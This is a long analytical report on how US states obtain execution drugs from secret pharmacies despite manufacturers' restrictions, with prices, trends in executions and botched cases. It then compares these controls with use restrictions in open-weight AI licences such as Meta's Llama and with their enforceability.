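Texas also turned to compounders after the manufacturers cut it off, as a timeline of the state's drug purchases shows (The Texas Tribune, 2014). In November 2018, BuzzFeed News identified a recent supplier as Greenpark Compounding Pharmacy in Houston. Documents showed that Texas had sent Greenpark the raw ingredients for pentobarbital in April 2015 and February 2016. Greenpark's head pharmacist said only that the pharmacy had tested drugs for the state, according to The Texas Tribune's *Houston-based pharmacy is supplier of state's execution drugs*.

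The state pharmacy board had cited Greenpark for 48 violations in eight years. In 2016 it put the pharmacy's licence on probation after Greenpark gave three children an anti-anxiety drug instead of a stomach medicine and one of them needed emergency care. A technician had forged quality-control documents about the mistake. Only eight of the 200 licensed compounding pharmacies in Texas had licences on probation or revoked.

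From 2019 until at least late 2023, Texas bought the drug from a branch of Rite-Away Pharmacy in suburban San Antonio. NPR identified the pharmacy in July 2024 from state and federal records, and one of the owners confirmed the sales. The pharmacist who made the drug said a state employee had first approached him at least seven years earlier. If he remembered correctly, Texas was talking to its next supplier before Greenpark's name became public.

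State employees drove the active ingredient, a powder, to Rite-Away in unmarked cars. The pharmacist made it into an injection, and only the owner and a few colleagues knew what he was doing. He thought the state had bought the powder from a chemical company. Texas was therefore buying the ingredient separately and paying the pharmacy mainly for its labour, sterile room and secrecy.

Inspectors had cited Rite-Away more than a dozen times in a decade for problems including failure to keep its facilities clean and sterile, incomplete records and mislabelled stock. The pharmacist confirmed that a technician had once left the sterile room and returned without changing gowns, but said he had made the execution drugs carefully. Another Rite-Away branch, owned by members of the same family, agreed to pay a $275,000 penalty in a federal case over opioid prescriptions, without admitting liability.

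The evidence does not show that only bad pharmacies take this work. A pharmacy with a poor record does have less reputation to lose, and Greenpark's place among the worst eight of 200 is hard to attribute to chance. But inspectors find faults at many compounders, and the evidence covers only the suppliers that reporters identified. A careful pharmacy with a clean record might be better at staying hidden.

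After NPR's report, an opponent of the death penalty complained in San Antonio Current's *Anti-death penalty group wants probe of San Antonio company* that Rite-Away had supplied a controlled drug to the state without a valid prescription. Whether or not a court would agree, the arrangement is odd, because compounders are exempt from the FDA's approval process on the premise that they serve individual patients, and there is no patient in an execution.

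### What the secrecy laws protect

Greenpark submitted a declaration to a court under the pseudonym "Pharmacy X" in June 2018, five months before BuzzFeed named it. It said that its decision to supply Texas "was and is contingent on Pharmacy X's identity remaining secret", and that it would stop doing business with the prison system if anyone disclosed its name. Texas had passed a law in 2015 to strengthen its existing secrecy, and it likewise defended that secrecy in court by arguing that pharmacies would be reluctant to sell if the public knew who they were.

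Tennessee made the argument again in November 2026, in litigation over its failed execution of Christa Pike. TMZ's *Christa Pike* (2026) reports that an anonymous official who buys the state's pentobarbital declared that the supplier would stop supplying the drug if the state revealed the supplier's name. The official said that suppliers feared harassment and retaliation against themselves and their employees.

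Every state that has carried out an execution since 2010 has adopted a secrecy law or policy, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New documents reveal Texas has spent more than $775,000 on lethal injection*. Legislators usually defend these laws as a safety measure, but the center says researchers have never found evidence of a credible threat against anyone involved in an execution. The fear may still be sincere, but suppliers' commercial reason for secrecy is better documented. In The Intercept's *Little Home Market* (2024), a former Bureau of Prisons official says that any company identified as a source "gets boycotted", and that such companies earn more from the drug's legitimate uses than from executions.

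Secrecy laws thus protect suppliers from the kind of campaign that worked on Lundbeck and Mylan, because investors, doctors and customers can't press a company they can't identify. When someone has broken a manufacturer's contract, the laws also hide the purchase from the manufacturer, and sometimes from the regulator. Smith (2026) reported in *New records show additional Indiana dollars paid* that Indiana's law bars anyone from using a supplier's identity as evidence in any civil or criminal case, and exempts suppliers from oversight by the pharmacy and medical licensing boards.

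The suppliers' threats to quit look credible. Missouri lost The Apothecary Shoppe once reporters named it, Foundation Care's new owner renounced the business, and Texas was using Rite-Away within about a year of Greenpark's exposure. But exposure seems to remove one supplier at a time, after long and expensive reporting, and the state can then switch to a pharmacy that hasn't been named. This probably explains why states defend secrecy so hard in court even though they have replaced every supplier they are known to have lost.

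### What the states pay

In 2011 Ohio could buy an execution dose of Lundbeck's pentobarbital for $2,158, but states now pay far more. In the table below, a dose is 5 grams, or two of Indiana's vials.

| Buyer | Purchase | Approximate cost per dose |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri, 2022 | Drugs for one execution | At least $20,500 |
| Idaho, by early 2024 | 15 grams for $50,000 | $17,000 |
| Indiana, February 2024 | 12 vials for $900,000 | $150,000 |
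| Texas, 2024–25 | 40 grams for more than $775,000 | $97,000 |
| Indiana, October 2026 | 6 vials for $275,000 | $92,000 |

The Missouri figure comes from public records described by Death Penalty News (2022). The Idaho figure comes from a purchase order with the supplier's name blacked out, which The Independent reported. The Texas calculation assumes that the money paid only for the two batches in the state's records.

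Tennessee has spent nearly $1.2 million on lethal injection drugs since January 2023, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Newly Obtained Records Reveal Tennessee Spent $1.2 Million for Lethal Injection Drugs* (2026). The Center's *Records request reveals Indiana Department of Corrections spent $900,000* mentions earlier records that put Tennessee's total for 2017 to 2025 at nearly $600,000. If both counts are complete, Tennessee has spent at least another $600,000 since the earlier count. Arizona paid $1.5 million for 1,000 vials in 2020.

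States also lose money when the drug expires. Indiana let $600,000 worth go to waste, and Idaho has spent $200,000 since 2023 on drugs that all expired unused.

These prices don't reflect what pentobarbital costs to make. Defence lawyers in Indiana said a hospital would pay about $9,000 for the six vials that cost the state $275,000. Rite-Away's pharmacist recalled charging "maybe two or three hundred a bottle", and less than $100,000 in total, even though Texas supplied the powder. He said prison staff told him he could charge more.

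Most of the price is therefore probably a payment for risk. A supplier that expects to lose other customers if it is named will want compensation in advance, and one that is breaking a manufacturer's contract will want more. The controls are therefore a kind of tax on executions that a state can pay. Secrecy also makes the tax harder for voters to see. Indiana took months to release its drug log after a newspaper asked for it, and Georgia fought for years over records that show payments of more than $1.1 million to at least one lethal injection contractor since the start of the pandemic. *This State Is Spending More on Lethal Injections* (Blau, 2026) found that Georgia carried out one execution in that time.

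### Manufactured vials come back

One practical drawback of compounding is that the drug expires quickly. In a case that McCullough (2023) covered, lawyers for Texas prisoners argued that federal standards require compounded pentobarbital to be used within 45 days. Texas had bought its latest supply in March 2021 and was still using it almost two years later, because it retested old vials and gave them new expiry dates. The lawyers complained that the state tested only one vial per batch, and only for sterility, even though compounded vials can differ from each other. Texas replied that prisoners had never shown that old drugs carried a real risk of severe pain. Manufacturers had counted on expiry to limit how long a state could use its stock, but expiry is a much weaker limit when the state sets its own dates.

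Records that NBC News obtained in October 2025 suggest that Texas has since also found manufactured pentobarbital. The state's stock included vials with "beyond-use" dates, which pharmacies put on compounded drugs, and vials with expiration dates, which manufacturers use. Texas acquired twenty of the vials with expiration dates in September 2024 and used them in four executions. It bought eight larger ones in February 2025. The state blacked out the source in the records.

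A date on a log is indirect evidence, since a clerk could label it with the wrong term. Indiana was more explicit before an execution in October 2025, when its corrections department told a court that a pharmaceutical manufacturer had produced its pentobarbital and that nobody had altered it afterwards. Indiana had also kept its first vials for nearly ten months before using any, which fits a manufactured drug better than a compounded one.

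If these vials came from a manufacturer rather than a compounding pharmacy, someone got them past the distribution controls. Two companies, Hikma and Sagent, make pentobarbital in the United States, and both object to its use in executions. Hikma writes to the states every year to repeat its objection. Sagent warned Idaho in 2024 that drugs diverted in breach of its controls could be counterfeit, stolen or contaminated. Neither company can easily trace any diversion while the states keep their sellers secret.

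In Indiana's latest purchase, a pharmacy may have supplied the drug without compounding it. The state paid $275,000 for six vials in late October 2026. Lawyers for the condemned prisoner, Jeffrey Weisheit, found the seller's name, Pharmaneek, on an invoice that officials had failed to black out properly. Pharmaneek is an Indiana pharmacy facing possible suspension for alleged violations of the limits on compounding. Rahman (2026), in *Indiana executes murderer with drug linked to pharmacy facing state probe*, reported the lawyers' claim that the state paid Pharmaneek one day after the pharmacy board ordered it to show why it should not be shut down. Indiana executed Weisheit on 5 November and has not confirmed the supplier.

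The invoice doesn't show whether Pharmaneek made the drug or resold a manufacturer's product, which matters for end-use control. If Pharmaneek was a reseller, it bought the finished product from someone, so a clause like the one Par used in Indiana, which barred wholesalers from selling to likely resellers, could in principle have prevented the resale.

### Could the ingredient makers refuse?

A compounding pharmacy still needs the active ingredient, and far fewer companies can make the ingredient than can turn it into an injection. A company that wants to make it in bulk must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which publishes a notice of each application. When a state buys the ingredient as a powder, as Texas seems to have done, the maker may be selling directly to the end user. The maker could then ask what the powder is for and prohibit its use in executions as a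 term of the sale, which Lundbeck's old wholesalers had no reason to do.

The best-documented case is the federal supply of 2018 to 2020. Reporters have linked it to Absolute Standards, a Connecticut firm with 21 employees that makes materials for calibrating laboratory instruments. The firm applied to the DEA in August 2018, and two months later the Bureau of Prisons received the first batch described in Campos's declaration. The owner, John Criscio, denied any part in the executions. But a person who met Criscio and the firm's director to ask about execution drugs told The Intercept that they described making the ingredient for the federal government. The person said the men had read that nobody could get it and realised they already knew how to make it.

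By that account, Absolute Standards had the chance to become a supplier because other companies had refused. Drug manufacturers sell mostly to hospitals and have a reputation with doctors to protect, while a small chemical firm may have no such customers. One modest order can supply executions for years. A former official told The Intercept that bureau staff had phoned as many companies as they could to find a willing producer, but didn't remember how the bureau found Absolute Standards.

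Politicians and campaigners then pressed the supposed supplier, Absolute Standards. Two members of Congress sent it eleven questions in July 2020, which it didn't answer. Connecticut's attorney general wrote in May 2021 that supplying execution drugs was contrary to the state's values. After a television programme named the firm in April 2024, activists began a campaign against it, as The Intercept (2024) reported. Criscio then told state lawmakers in a letter that the company had stopped making pentobarbital in December 2020 and had "no intention" of resuming, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Federal execution drug supplier says it will no longer produce pentobarbital*. He did not say in the letter whether the firm had supplied the government.

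If Criscio's date is right, production ended before the attorney general wrote and more than three years before the campaign. The congressional letter and the early press reports might have influenced him, but the government may have had all it needed, since its run of executions ended the month after production did. The campaign did get a promise not to resume production.

Connecticut legislators tried to turn that promise into law. *An Act Prohibiting Certain Conduct Concerning Drugs and Medical Devices* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2025) would have barred businesses in the state from making, compounding, testing or selling drugs for executions. The bill stalled, and its sponsors moved the idea into a bill about abortion drugs, which the judiciary committee approved 28 to 13. That version let the state refuse or revoke the registration of a business that knows its products will be used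 in an execution (CT Mirror, 2025).

The word "knows" would have left a large gap. The director of Absolute Standards had told Reuters in 2020 that he didn't always keep track of what customers did with his products, and a prison that wanted the ingredient would have good reason not to disclose its purpose. Requiring sellers to ask buyers about their intended use would have closed some of that gap.

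Senator John Kissel, who opposed the proposed law, said it was wrong for Connecticut to impose its view of the death penalty on other states by restricting a lawful sale. He and a colleague also thought courts would strike it down, because the US Constitution limits a state's power to interfere with trade between states. Kissel relied on a 1978 case in which New Jersey refused to accept waste from Philadelphia. The comparison is imperfect, since New Jersey shut out other states' waste, while Connecticut would have restricted its own companies. But Connecticut has abolished the death penalty, so in practice the law would have affected only buyers elsewhere.

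A ban in one state would also leave chemical firms in other states free to take the business. The DEA could control ingredient makers nationally, but the federal government wants the drug to remain available. On his first day back in office in 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to help ensure that every death-penalty state has enough lethal injection drugs. The DEA refused to give The Intercept Absolute Standards' applications to make pentobarbital, partly on the ground that they contained information classified to protect national security.

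## What the shortages did to executions

Texas and Missouri kept executing prisoners by buying drugs from secret suppliers, but other states went years without an execution. Nationally, executions fell from 52 in 2009 to 20 in 2016. They then rose to 47 in 2025, nine years after the last approved manufacturer restricted its drugs.

### The yearly count

The yearly totals below come from the Death Penalty Information Center's *Facts About the Death Penalty* (2026). For 2026, the center's *Executions and Stays 2026* (2026) lists 40 executions by 3 December. The Army executed Nidal Hasan two days later, as Pantazi reported in *U.S. military executes Fort Hood shooter by firing squad* (2026).

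| Year | Executions | Year | Executions | Year | Executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 52 | 2015 | 28 | 2021 | 11 |
| 2010 | 46 | 2016 | 20 | 2022 | 18 |
| 2011 | 43 | 2017 | 23 | 2023 | 24 |
| 2012 | 43 | 2018 | 25 | 2024 | 25 |
| 2013 | 39 | 2019 | 22 | 2025 | 47 |
| 2014 | 35 | 2020 | 17 | 2026, to 5 December | 41 |

Executions were declining well before the drug shortage, from 98 in 1999 to 52 in 2009. The 2009 total was also high for its time, probably because some of those executions had been delayed. Courts had put executions on hold while the Supreme Court considered Kentucky's lethal injection method in *Baze v. Rees*, and only 37 took place in 2008.

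Texas is a useful comparison for the following decade because it kept finding drugs. It executed 120 people in the 2010s, including about ten a year in the second half of the decade (Berger 2020, *Courts, Culture, and the Lethal Injection Stalemate*), which implies a fall from roughly 70 executions in the first five years to 50 in the next five. In the rest of the country the total halved, from about 136 to 68. If it had fallen only as fast as in Texas, those states would have carried out about 30 more executions. That difference is a crude measure of everything that differed in the other states, including drug shortages but also botched executions, governors' decisions and abolition.

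One or two states can explain most of the later changes. Arkansas's four executions in 2017 account for all of that year's rise. In 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic delayed many executions, the federal government carried out 13 of the country's 28 executions. The states carried out 15, compared with 47 in the previous two years.

Florida accounts for at least half of the jump in 2025. It executed 19 people that year, according to Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026), and had never before executed more than eight in a year. By early December 2026 it had executed another 21, while the rest of the country had executed 20, down from 28 in 2025.

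### Other reasons for the decline

Courts imposed at least 310 death sentences a year in the mid-1990s and only 23 in 2025, but a drop in sentencing takes decades to affect executions. Half of the 39 prisoners in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Execution List 2026* (2026), which runs to 19 November, had been sentenced at least 25 years earlier. The drop in sentencing after 2000 can therefore explain only a little of the fall in executions between 2009 and 2016. It probably affected executions sooner in Texas, where the typical wait between sentence and execution was 19 years in 2026.

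Court stays affected executions most before the shortage. Between 2006 and 2008, courts granted stays to at least forty prisoners who had challenged lethal injection. The Supreme Court has since upheld three states' execution methods, and in 2025 it denied every request for a stay, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI Year End Report 2025* (2025).

Governors now have more influence over executions. Nineteen of the 61 executions scheduled for 2026 did not happen on the planned date, and in eleven of those cases the governor of Ohio or Pennsylvania had granted a reprieve. The rise in Florida's executions was also a governor's choice, since Ron DeSantis has complete discretion to select prisoners and set dates. Robin Maher, director of the Death Penalty Information Center, told Axios that the 2025 increase reflected the Trump administration's enthusiasm for executions and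 the acquiescence of some state officials. Governors can also commute many death sentences without much changing the number of executions. In November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, granted what the Death Penalty Information Center (2026) calls the largest mass commutation of death sentences in US history, but California had not executed anyone for many years.

A governor's decision can also depend on drug supply. In *The Surprising Cause of Increasingly Horrific Executions*, Boynton (2025) recounts that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, said in 2020 that lethal injection was "impossible from a practical point of view". But in 2019 he had postponed an execution because a federal judge thought Ohio's method would cause severe pain. It is hard to say how many of Ohio's eight reprieves in 2026 resulted from the shortage.

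Berger thinks problems with lethal injection were a significant cause of the decline but doesn't estimate how many executions they prevented. No study seems to have isolated the effect of drug supply. Isolating it would be difficult because secrecy laws hide which states have drugs, and officials have reasons to exaggerate the shortage. They cite it when they ask courts not to interfere and legislators for more secrecy.

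### States that stopped and states that found drugs

Thirteen states carried out four or more executions in the 2010s. Another thirteen jurisdictions with the death penalty carried out none between 2011 and 2019. Berger calls this a stalemate because neither supporters nor opponents of the death penalty could expect to win.

Louisiana is one of the clearest cases of a state that stopped executions because it couldn't get drugs. *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year*, a report by Death Penalty Focus, which opposes capital punishment, attributes the state's 15 years without an execution to the shortage. Texas bought drugs from compounding pharmacies for much of that period. Because states sometimes share drugs and advice, Berger infers that a state that really wanted drugs could probably find them. Officials in a state where voters are divided have less reason to try,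 and a shortage gives them an excuse that offends neither side.

Many states that stopped executions had problems other than drug shortages. Berger cites the law professor Brandon Garrett's list of eleven states where lethal injection problems had put executions on hold. It includes Oklahoma, which stopped after botching executions, and Oregon and Pennsylvania, where governors had declared moratoriums. Having drugs did not guarantee executions. Virginia could still buy them, at a high price, but it carried out only eight executions in the 2010s and abolished the death penalty in 2021.

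The shortages seem to have stopped executions mainly where officials weren't determined to continue. Elsewhere they delayed executions, sometimes for years. Arkansas executed nobody for twelve years, then executed four people in about a week once it had the drugs.

### New drugs

None of the 39 prisoners on the 2026 list was executed with thiopental, the drug that ran short first. Florida began its 20 executions with etomidate, another anaesthetic. Oklahoma and Alabama began seven with midazolam, and Texas, Arizona, Tennessee and Indiana used pentobarbital alone for the other 12.

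Some of these substitutes worked badly at first. In 2014 Arizona, Ohio and Oklahoma botched executions with new drug combinations, and all three then stopped executing people. By 2020 only Ohio had resumed, and it later stopped again. The federal judge in the Ohio case found that midazolam has no painkilling effect, but he refused to stop the execution because the Supreme Court requires a prisoner to propose a less painful method that the state could readily use.

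The controls also created a problem for prisoners, who must identify an available alternative when they challenge an execution method. In *Glossip v. Gross* (2015), prisoners challenged Oklahoma's use of midazolam, but the trial court found that the state could no longer get thiopental or pentobarbital. The campaign against those older drugs had made it harder for prisoners to propose them as the alternative.

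### Nitrogen and firing squads

In January 2024 Alabama executed Kenneth Smith with nitrogen gas, which kills by replacing the oxygen a person breathes. No state or country had executed anyone this way before. Louisiana used the same method when it resumed executions in 2025.

A supplier's ban on nitrogen would probably be harder to enforce than one on pentobarbital, because nitrogen makes up most of the air and many industries buy it. In June 2026, however, a federal judge found Alabama's nitrogen procedure unconstitutional and permanently barred the state from using it on Jeffery Lee, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI's 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). It was the first time a federal court had rejected an execution method under the Supreme Court's current test. Alabama went back to lethal injection and executed Lee in September, so the ruling delayed his death by about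 three months.

South Carolina executed Brad Sigmon by firing squad in 2025, and Idaho made the firing squad its main method in July 2026. Idaho had let its drugs expire unused, but in 2024 it had also failed to find a usable vein in a prisoner, Thomas Creech. Its new firing squad chamber cost almost $1 million, about what Indiana paid for twelve vials of pentobarbital. A state with such a chamber can carry out executions without dealing with drug companies.

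The Army's choice of a firing squad for Hasan had less to do with drugs. Slayton (2026) reports in *Army executes Nidal Hasan by firing squad* that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth recommended it, and that the Army originally planned to execute military prisoners at the federal prison in Terre Haute, Indiana. The Justice Department report that restored pentobarbital for civilian federal executions in April also proposed firing squads, electrocution and gas. By early December the federal government had not used pentobarbital again. Only three people were on its civilian death row in late 2025.

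Suppliers have extended their restrictions beyond drugs. Boynton cites a 2023 report that some manufacturers had banned the use of their intravenous equipment in executions.

### Did the controls make executions crueller?

Boynton argues that campaigners are partly responsible for increasingly inhumane executions. After the Supreme Court upheld lethal injection in 2008, campaigners pressured the companies that supplied the drugs. States that could no longer get the usual drugs tried new ones, hid their suppliers and turned to other methods. Boynton's main example is the execution of Smith.

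Alabama's use of nitrogen is weaker evidence of what the shortages did, because the state could still get drugs. It had repeatedly struggled to get needles into prisoners' veins. In 2018 it gave up trying to execute Doyle Hamm after two and a half hours, and in 2022 officials spent three hours trying to insert lines into Joe Nathan James before they executed him. A different drug would not have solved the problem in either case. The failures of 2014 are better evidence for Boynton's argument, because states were then trying new drug combinations after losing access to the ones they knew.

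Lain argues instead that lethal injection was never humane and that the public didn't know. The evidence includes a 2020 study of autopsies that found acute pulmonary oedema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, in 84% of cases. The condition can feel like drowning, but an autopsy cannot show whether the prisoner was conscious at the time. According to ABC News, specialists quoted in the Justice Department's 2026 report said a lethal dose of pentobarbital causes unconsciousness first.

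The largest count of visible failures comes from Reprieve's *Lethal injection in the modern era* (2024). Researchers combined four existing lists of botched executions and checked each case for signs such as repeated attempts to find a vein, evidence of consciousness after the drugs were injected, or visible pain. They classed 73 of the 1,407 lethal injections carried out or attempted between 1977 and 2023 as botched, or about 5%. They left out cases where the reports had too little detail to be sure.

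Reprieve's main finding was that states botched 8% of executions of Black prisoners (37 of 465) and 4% of executions of white prisoners (28 of 780). The odds of a botched execution were about 130% higher for Black prisoners before adjusting for age and gender, and 220% higher after. The researchers could not explain the gap, since problems with veins were almost equally common in the botched executions of both groups.

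Reprieve's study gives Lain some support. It found botched executions with thiopental, pentobarbital and midazolam, and several very long ones happened before the shortage. Texas took more than an hour to execute Elliot Johnson in 1987, and Ohio gave up trying to execute Romell Broom in September 2009 after more than two hours. This shows that the old drugs sometimes failed, but not that they failed as often as the new ones. Reprieve also had a stake in the findings because it had helped organise the drug restrictions.

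Counts of botched executions depend heavily on definitions. The Death Penalty Information Center's list had reached 64 by May 2026, fewer than Reprieve had counted more than two years earlier. Lain reports that about a third of lethal injections in 2022 went wrong, far above Reprieve's long-run average of 5%. Executions may have become worse, or witnesses may have started watching more closely.

Lain and Boynton could both be right. Lethal injection may always have caused more suffering than its supporters promised, and the shortages may still have made some executions worse. The evidence that they did is good for a few executions in 2014 but thin for the whole period. States chose to use methods they hadn't tested, but companies and campaigners could see after 2014 that some states would accept a worse drug rather than stop, so they can't ignore the substitutes. An AI company would face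 the same problem if it refused a well-tested model to a customer who then used a less reliable one for the same purpose.

### The failed execution of Christa Pike

On 30 September 2026, Tennessee tried to execute Christa Pike with two doses of pentobarbital, but she survived. Officials took her to hospital, and one of her lawyers said the next day that she was in critical condition. Governor Bill Lee ordered an outside review and postponed the state's next execution until at least October 2027.

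Pike's lawyers believe the drug collected in her arms instead of entering her bloodstream, according to Miller and Mesa's *Map of States With Most Executions* (2026). If so, the restrictions on drug sales contributed little to the problem. Tennessee had already called off the execution of Tony Carruthers in May because it couldn't find a suitable vein.

The other possibility is that the drug was weak or defective. If so, the controls may have contributed by pushing Tennessee towards a secret supplier. The state had executed Anthony Hines with pentobarbital seven weeks earlier, which is some evidence against this explanation, though the vials may have come from different batches.

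Pike's survival stopped executions in Tennessee for longer than the nitrogen ruling delayed Lee's execution in Alabama, and it may also have affected public opinion. A Gallup poll taken afterwards found that 49% of Americans supported the death penalty, down from 52% a year earlier and the lowest figure since 1971.

### Harm to patients

Besides hospitals, the restrictions affected terminally ill people who wanted a legal assisted death, because doctors prescribed some of the same barbiturates for that purpose. Riley studied the overlap between drugs used in executions and in assisted deaths in 2017 and found that these patients' access had worsened. They were a much smaller group than the surgical patients in the propofol dispute, and few hospitals or medical associations were likely to campaign for them.

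Prisons' own stocks can also matter in an emergency. Berger cites an April 2020 news report in which doctors said execution drugs could help COVID-19 patients, though the amounts would have been small.

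## Meta's Llama licence and other use limits on downloadable models

If a prison obtained a company's drug against its wishes, the company could still refuse later orders. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users don't need to come back to it for more, so it has to set any limits in advance, in the licence or in the model itself. Meta's Llama licence banned military use, but researchers linked to China's military used a Llama model.

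### What the Llama licence requires

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) is meant to bind anyone who clicks "I Accept" or who uses or distributes any part of the model. Employees authorised to accept for their employer bind the employer too. Meta lets users run, copy, change and pass on the model free of charge, although the very largest technology companies need separate permission.

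The licence incorporates a separate policy that lists the forbidden uses. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, users may not use the model, "or allow others to use" it, for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The policy also bans weapons development, malware, fraud and the operation of critical infrastructure. Some of these bans are so broad that an electric company could not use Llama to help manage a city's grid, according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*.

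Anyone who passes on Llama, or a product that contains it, must include a copy of the licence. Meta lets people pass the model to almost anyone and relies on them to pass on the terms, whereas Par Pharmaceuticals barred its wholesalers from selling to likely resellers.

If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the licence. The user must then delete the model and stop using it, and in practice Meta relies on them to do so. Any dispute goes to the California courts. The licence sets no penalty and gives Meta no right to inspect how people use the model. Meta acknowledges in its FAQ that it can't see what goes into or comes out of a downloaded model, so it provides an email address for reporting violations.

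### ChatBIT and the American contractors

In a paper from June 2024, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they built from Meta's Llama 2. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers trained the model further on military dialogues to process intelligence and answer questions for operational decisions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command.

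Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* already prohibited military use. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported on the paper for Reuters that November in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. Meta's director of public policy told them that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized", but they noted that Meta had few ways to enforce its terms because anyone could download the model.

ChatBIT probably gave the PLA little. The researchers had used only 100,000 dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice president, called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the data behind most such models. Pineau had an obvious reason to play down ChatBIT's importance, but the researchers did not define the performance they claimed for it or say whether anyone was using it. Pomfret and Pang also found a paper in which two employees of a Chinese state aircraft company described using Llama 2 for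 electronic warfare. The papers are stronger evidence that users could easily ignore the licence than that they gained much by doing so.

A developer may learn of a breach only when someone else makes it public. Lundbeck learned from reporters that Oklahoma was using its pentobarbital, and ChatBIT became public because its makers wrote a paper about it. If a military laboratory had used Llama and published nothing, Meta might never have known.

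In the same month as the Reuters report, Meta changed its policy to let US government agencies use Llama, according to RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies. *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model* names the arms maker Lockheed Martin and the software company Oracle among Meta's partners. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster, and Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyse data.

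Meta made this change by granting exceptions. The April 2025 policy for Llama 4 still bans military use for everyone, but under the FAQ, government agencies can ask for permission case by case. A company is free to permit one customer a use it forbids another. In practice, though, the exceptions made the ban depend on who the user was, since American contractors were allowed to do military work with Llama and the PLA was not. Export licensing works in a similar way, except that the authority decides before the goods leave the country, whereas the Chinese researchers already had the file.

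### What happened to the ban

Meta kept the main clauses through several versions of the licence. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and the Llama 4 licence have nearly the same wording on who is bound, what they must pass on and what happens after a breach.

In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. But in August it released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) by Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models. Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that requires little more than attribution and permits any use, so an army can use Muse Glimmer without asking Meta.

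In October Meta also published the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, under a new licence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms" and mentions no forbidden uses, though the licence may still contain some.

Competition probably explains the looser terms for Muse Glimmer. *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) describes the release as part of an attempt to win developers back from Chinese rivals. Developers choosing between free models have little reason to pick the one with more conditions. Drug companies, by contrast, were pushed by their investors towards tighter restrictions.

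### Could Meta win in court?

The drug companies had trouble in Nevada because a contract binds only the people who made it. Copyright would solve this problem for an AI developer because it applies to everyone. Anyone who copied a copyrighted model without a valid licence would be infringing, even if they got the file from a stranger.

Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that developers probably have no copyright in their weights. Copyright doesn't protect purely functional things, and a court could see weights as just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, in which case developers may have nothing to license.

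The developer would then have to rely on contract law, which can't bind someone who never dealt with the developer. The Llama licence treats use as acceptance to avoid this problem, but a court might not hold users to terms they had never seen. Even a user who clicked "I Accept" has a possible defence, because federal copyright law can override state contract law. Some US courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright law leaves free to copy, though others are more willing to. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that the federal laws on computer intrusion and on bypassing copy protection would help the developer much.

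They do think that bans on harmful uses have better prospects than the common ban on customers training a competing model. But by December 2024 no developer had asked a court for damages or an injunction to enforce either kind of ban. Developers had only suspended accounts, which people don't need to run a downloaded model.

Developers had many opportunities to sue users who broke their licences. People used Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The licence almost certainly forbade this, but the developer did not sue them. San Francisco's city attorney did sue the owners of websites that made such images. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses to ban, partly because private terms can also discourage useful research. The Llama 4 policy, for example, forbids circumventing the model's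 safety measures and makes no exception for researchers who are testing them.

No court seems to have settled the question since, so the argument is still a prediction. A developer would have a reasonable case against an American company that accepted the licence and then openly broke it, but a much weaker one against the PLA, because a California court can't make a laboratory in Beijing delete the model.

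### Enforcement without a court

Responsible-AI licences, or RAILs, list forbidden uses. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) analysed 77 clauses from seven licences, including Llama 2's, and sorted them into 22 types. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Standard wording would make such terms easier to follow, because a company's lawyers would only have to learn them once. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) calls for better ways to check whether users comply.

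The best reply to Henderson and Lemley is that a licence can influence people who never expect to be sued. Lawyers at large companies try to prevent disputes, so they will usually advise against breaking a written term even if the other side might lose. Meta's exception is some evidence of this, because Lockheed Martin and the US agencies would not have needed permission if they had felt free to ignore the ban. However, Meta may also have wanted to be seen helping the US government.

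Hosting companies can enforce a licence too. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Hugging Face removed two models relating to China's leader, Xi Jinping, one of which had "Winnie the Pooh" in its name. Its staff cited a section of the licence on the project behind the models. Defenders of these licences are unlikely to promote this example of enforcement. Hugging Face published a redacted takedown request for one model and none for the other, so it is unclear who complained. The removals did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

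Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that websites and social media platforms have long had acceptable use policies and enforce them unevenly. But a social media company can at least delete a post or close an account. A developer has no such control over downloaded weights, so its terms mostly restrain users willing to follow them, like a careful contractor or the hospitals that signed Lundbeck's form.

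### How the terms get lost

A user who is willing to follow a restriction still has to know about it. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often restrictions disappear when programmers build a model into other software. The researchers took 9,112 popular models from Hugging Face and searched GitHub, a site for sharing software, for Python code that named them. A program then checked that the code ran the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This left about 136,000 software projects and 6,999 models.

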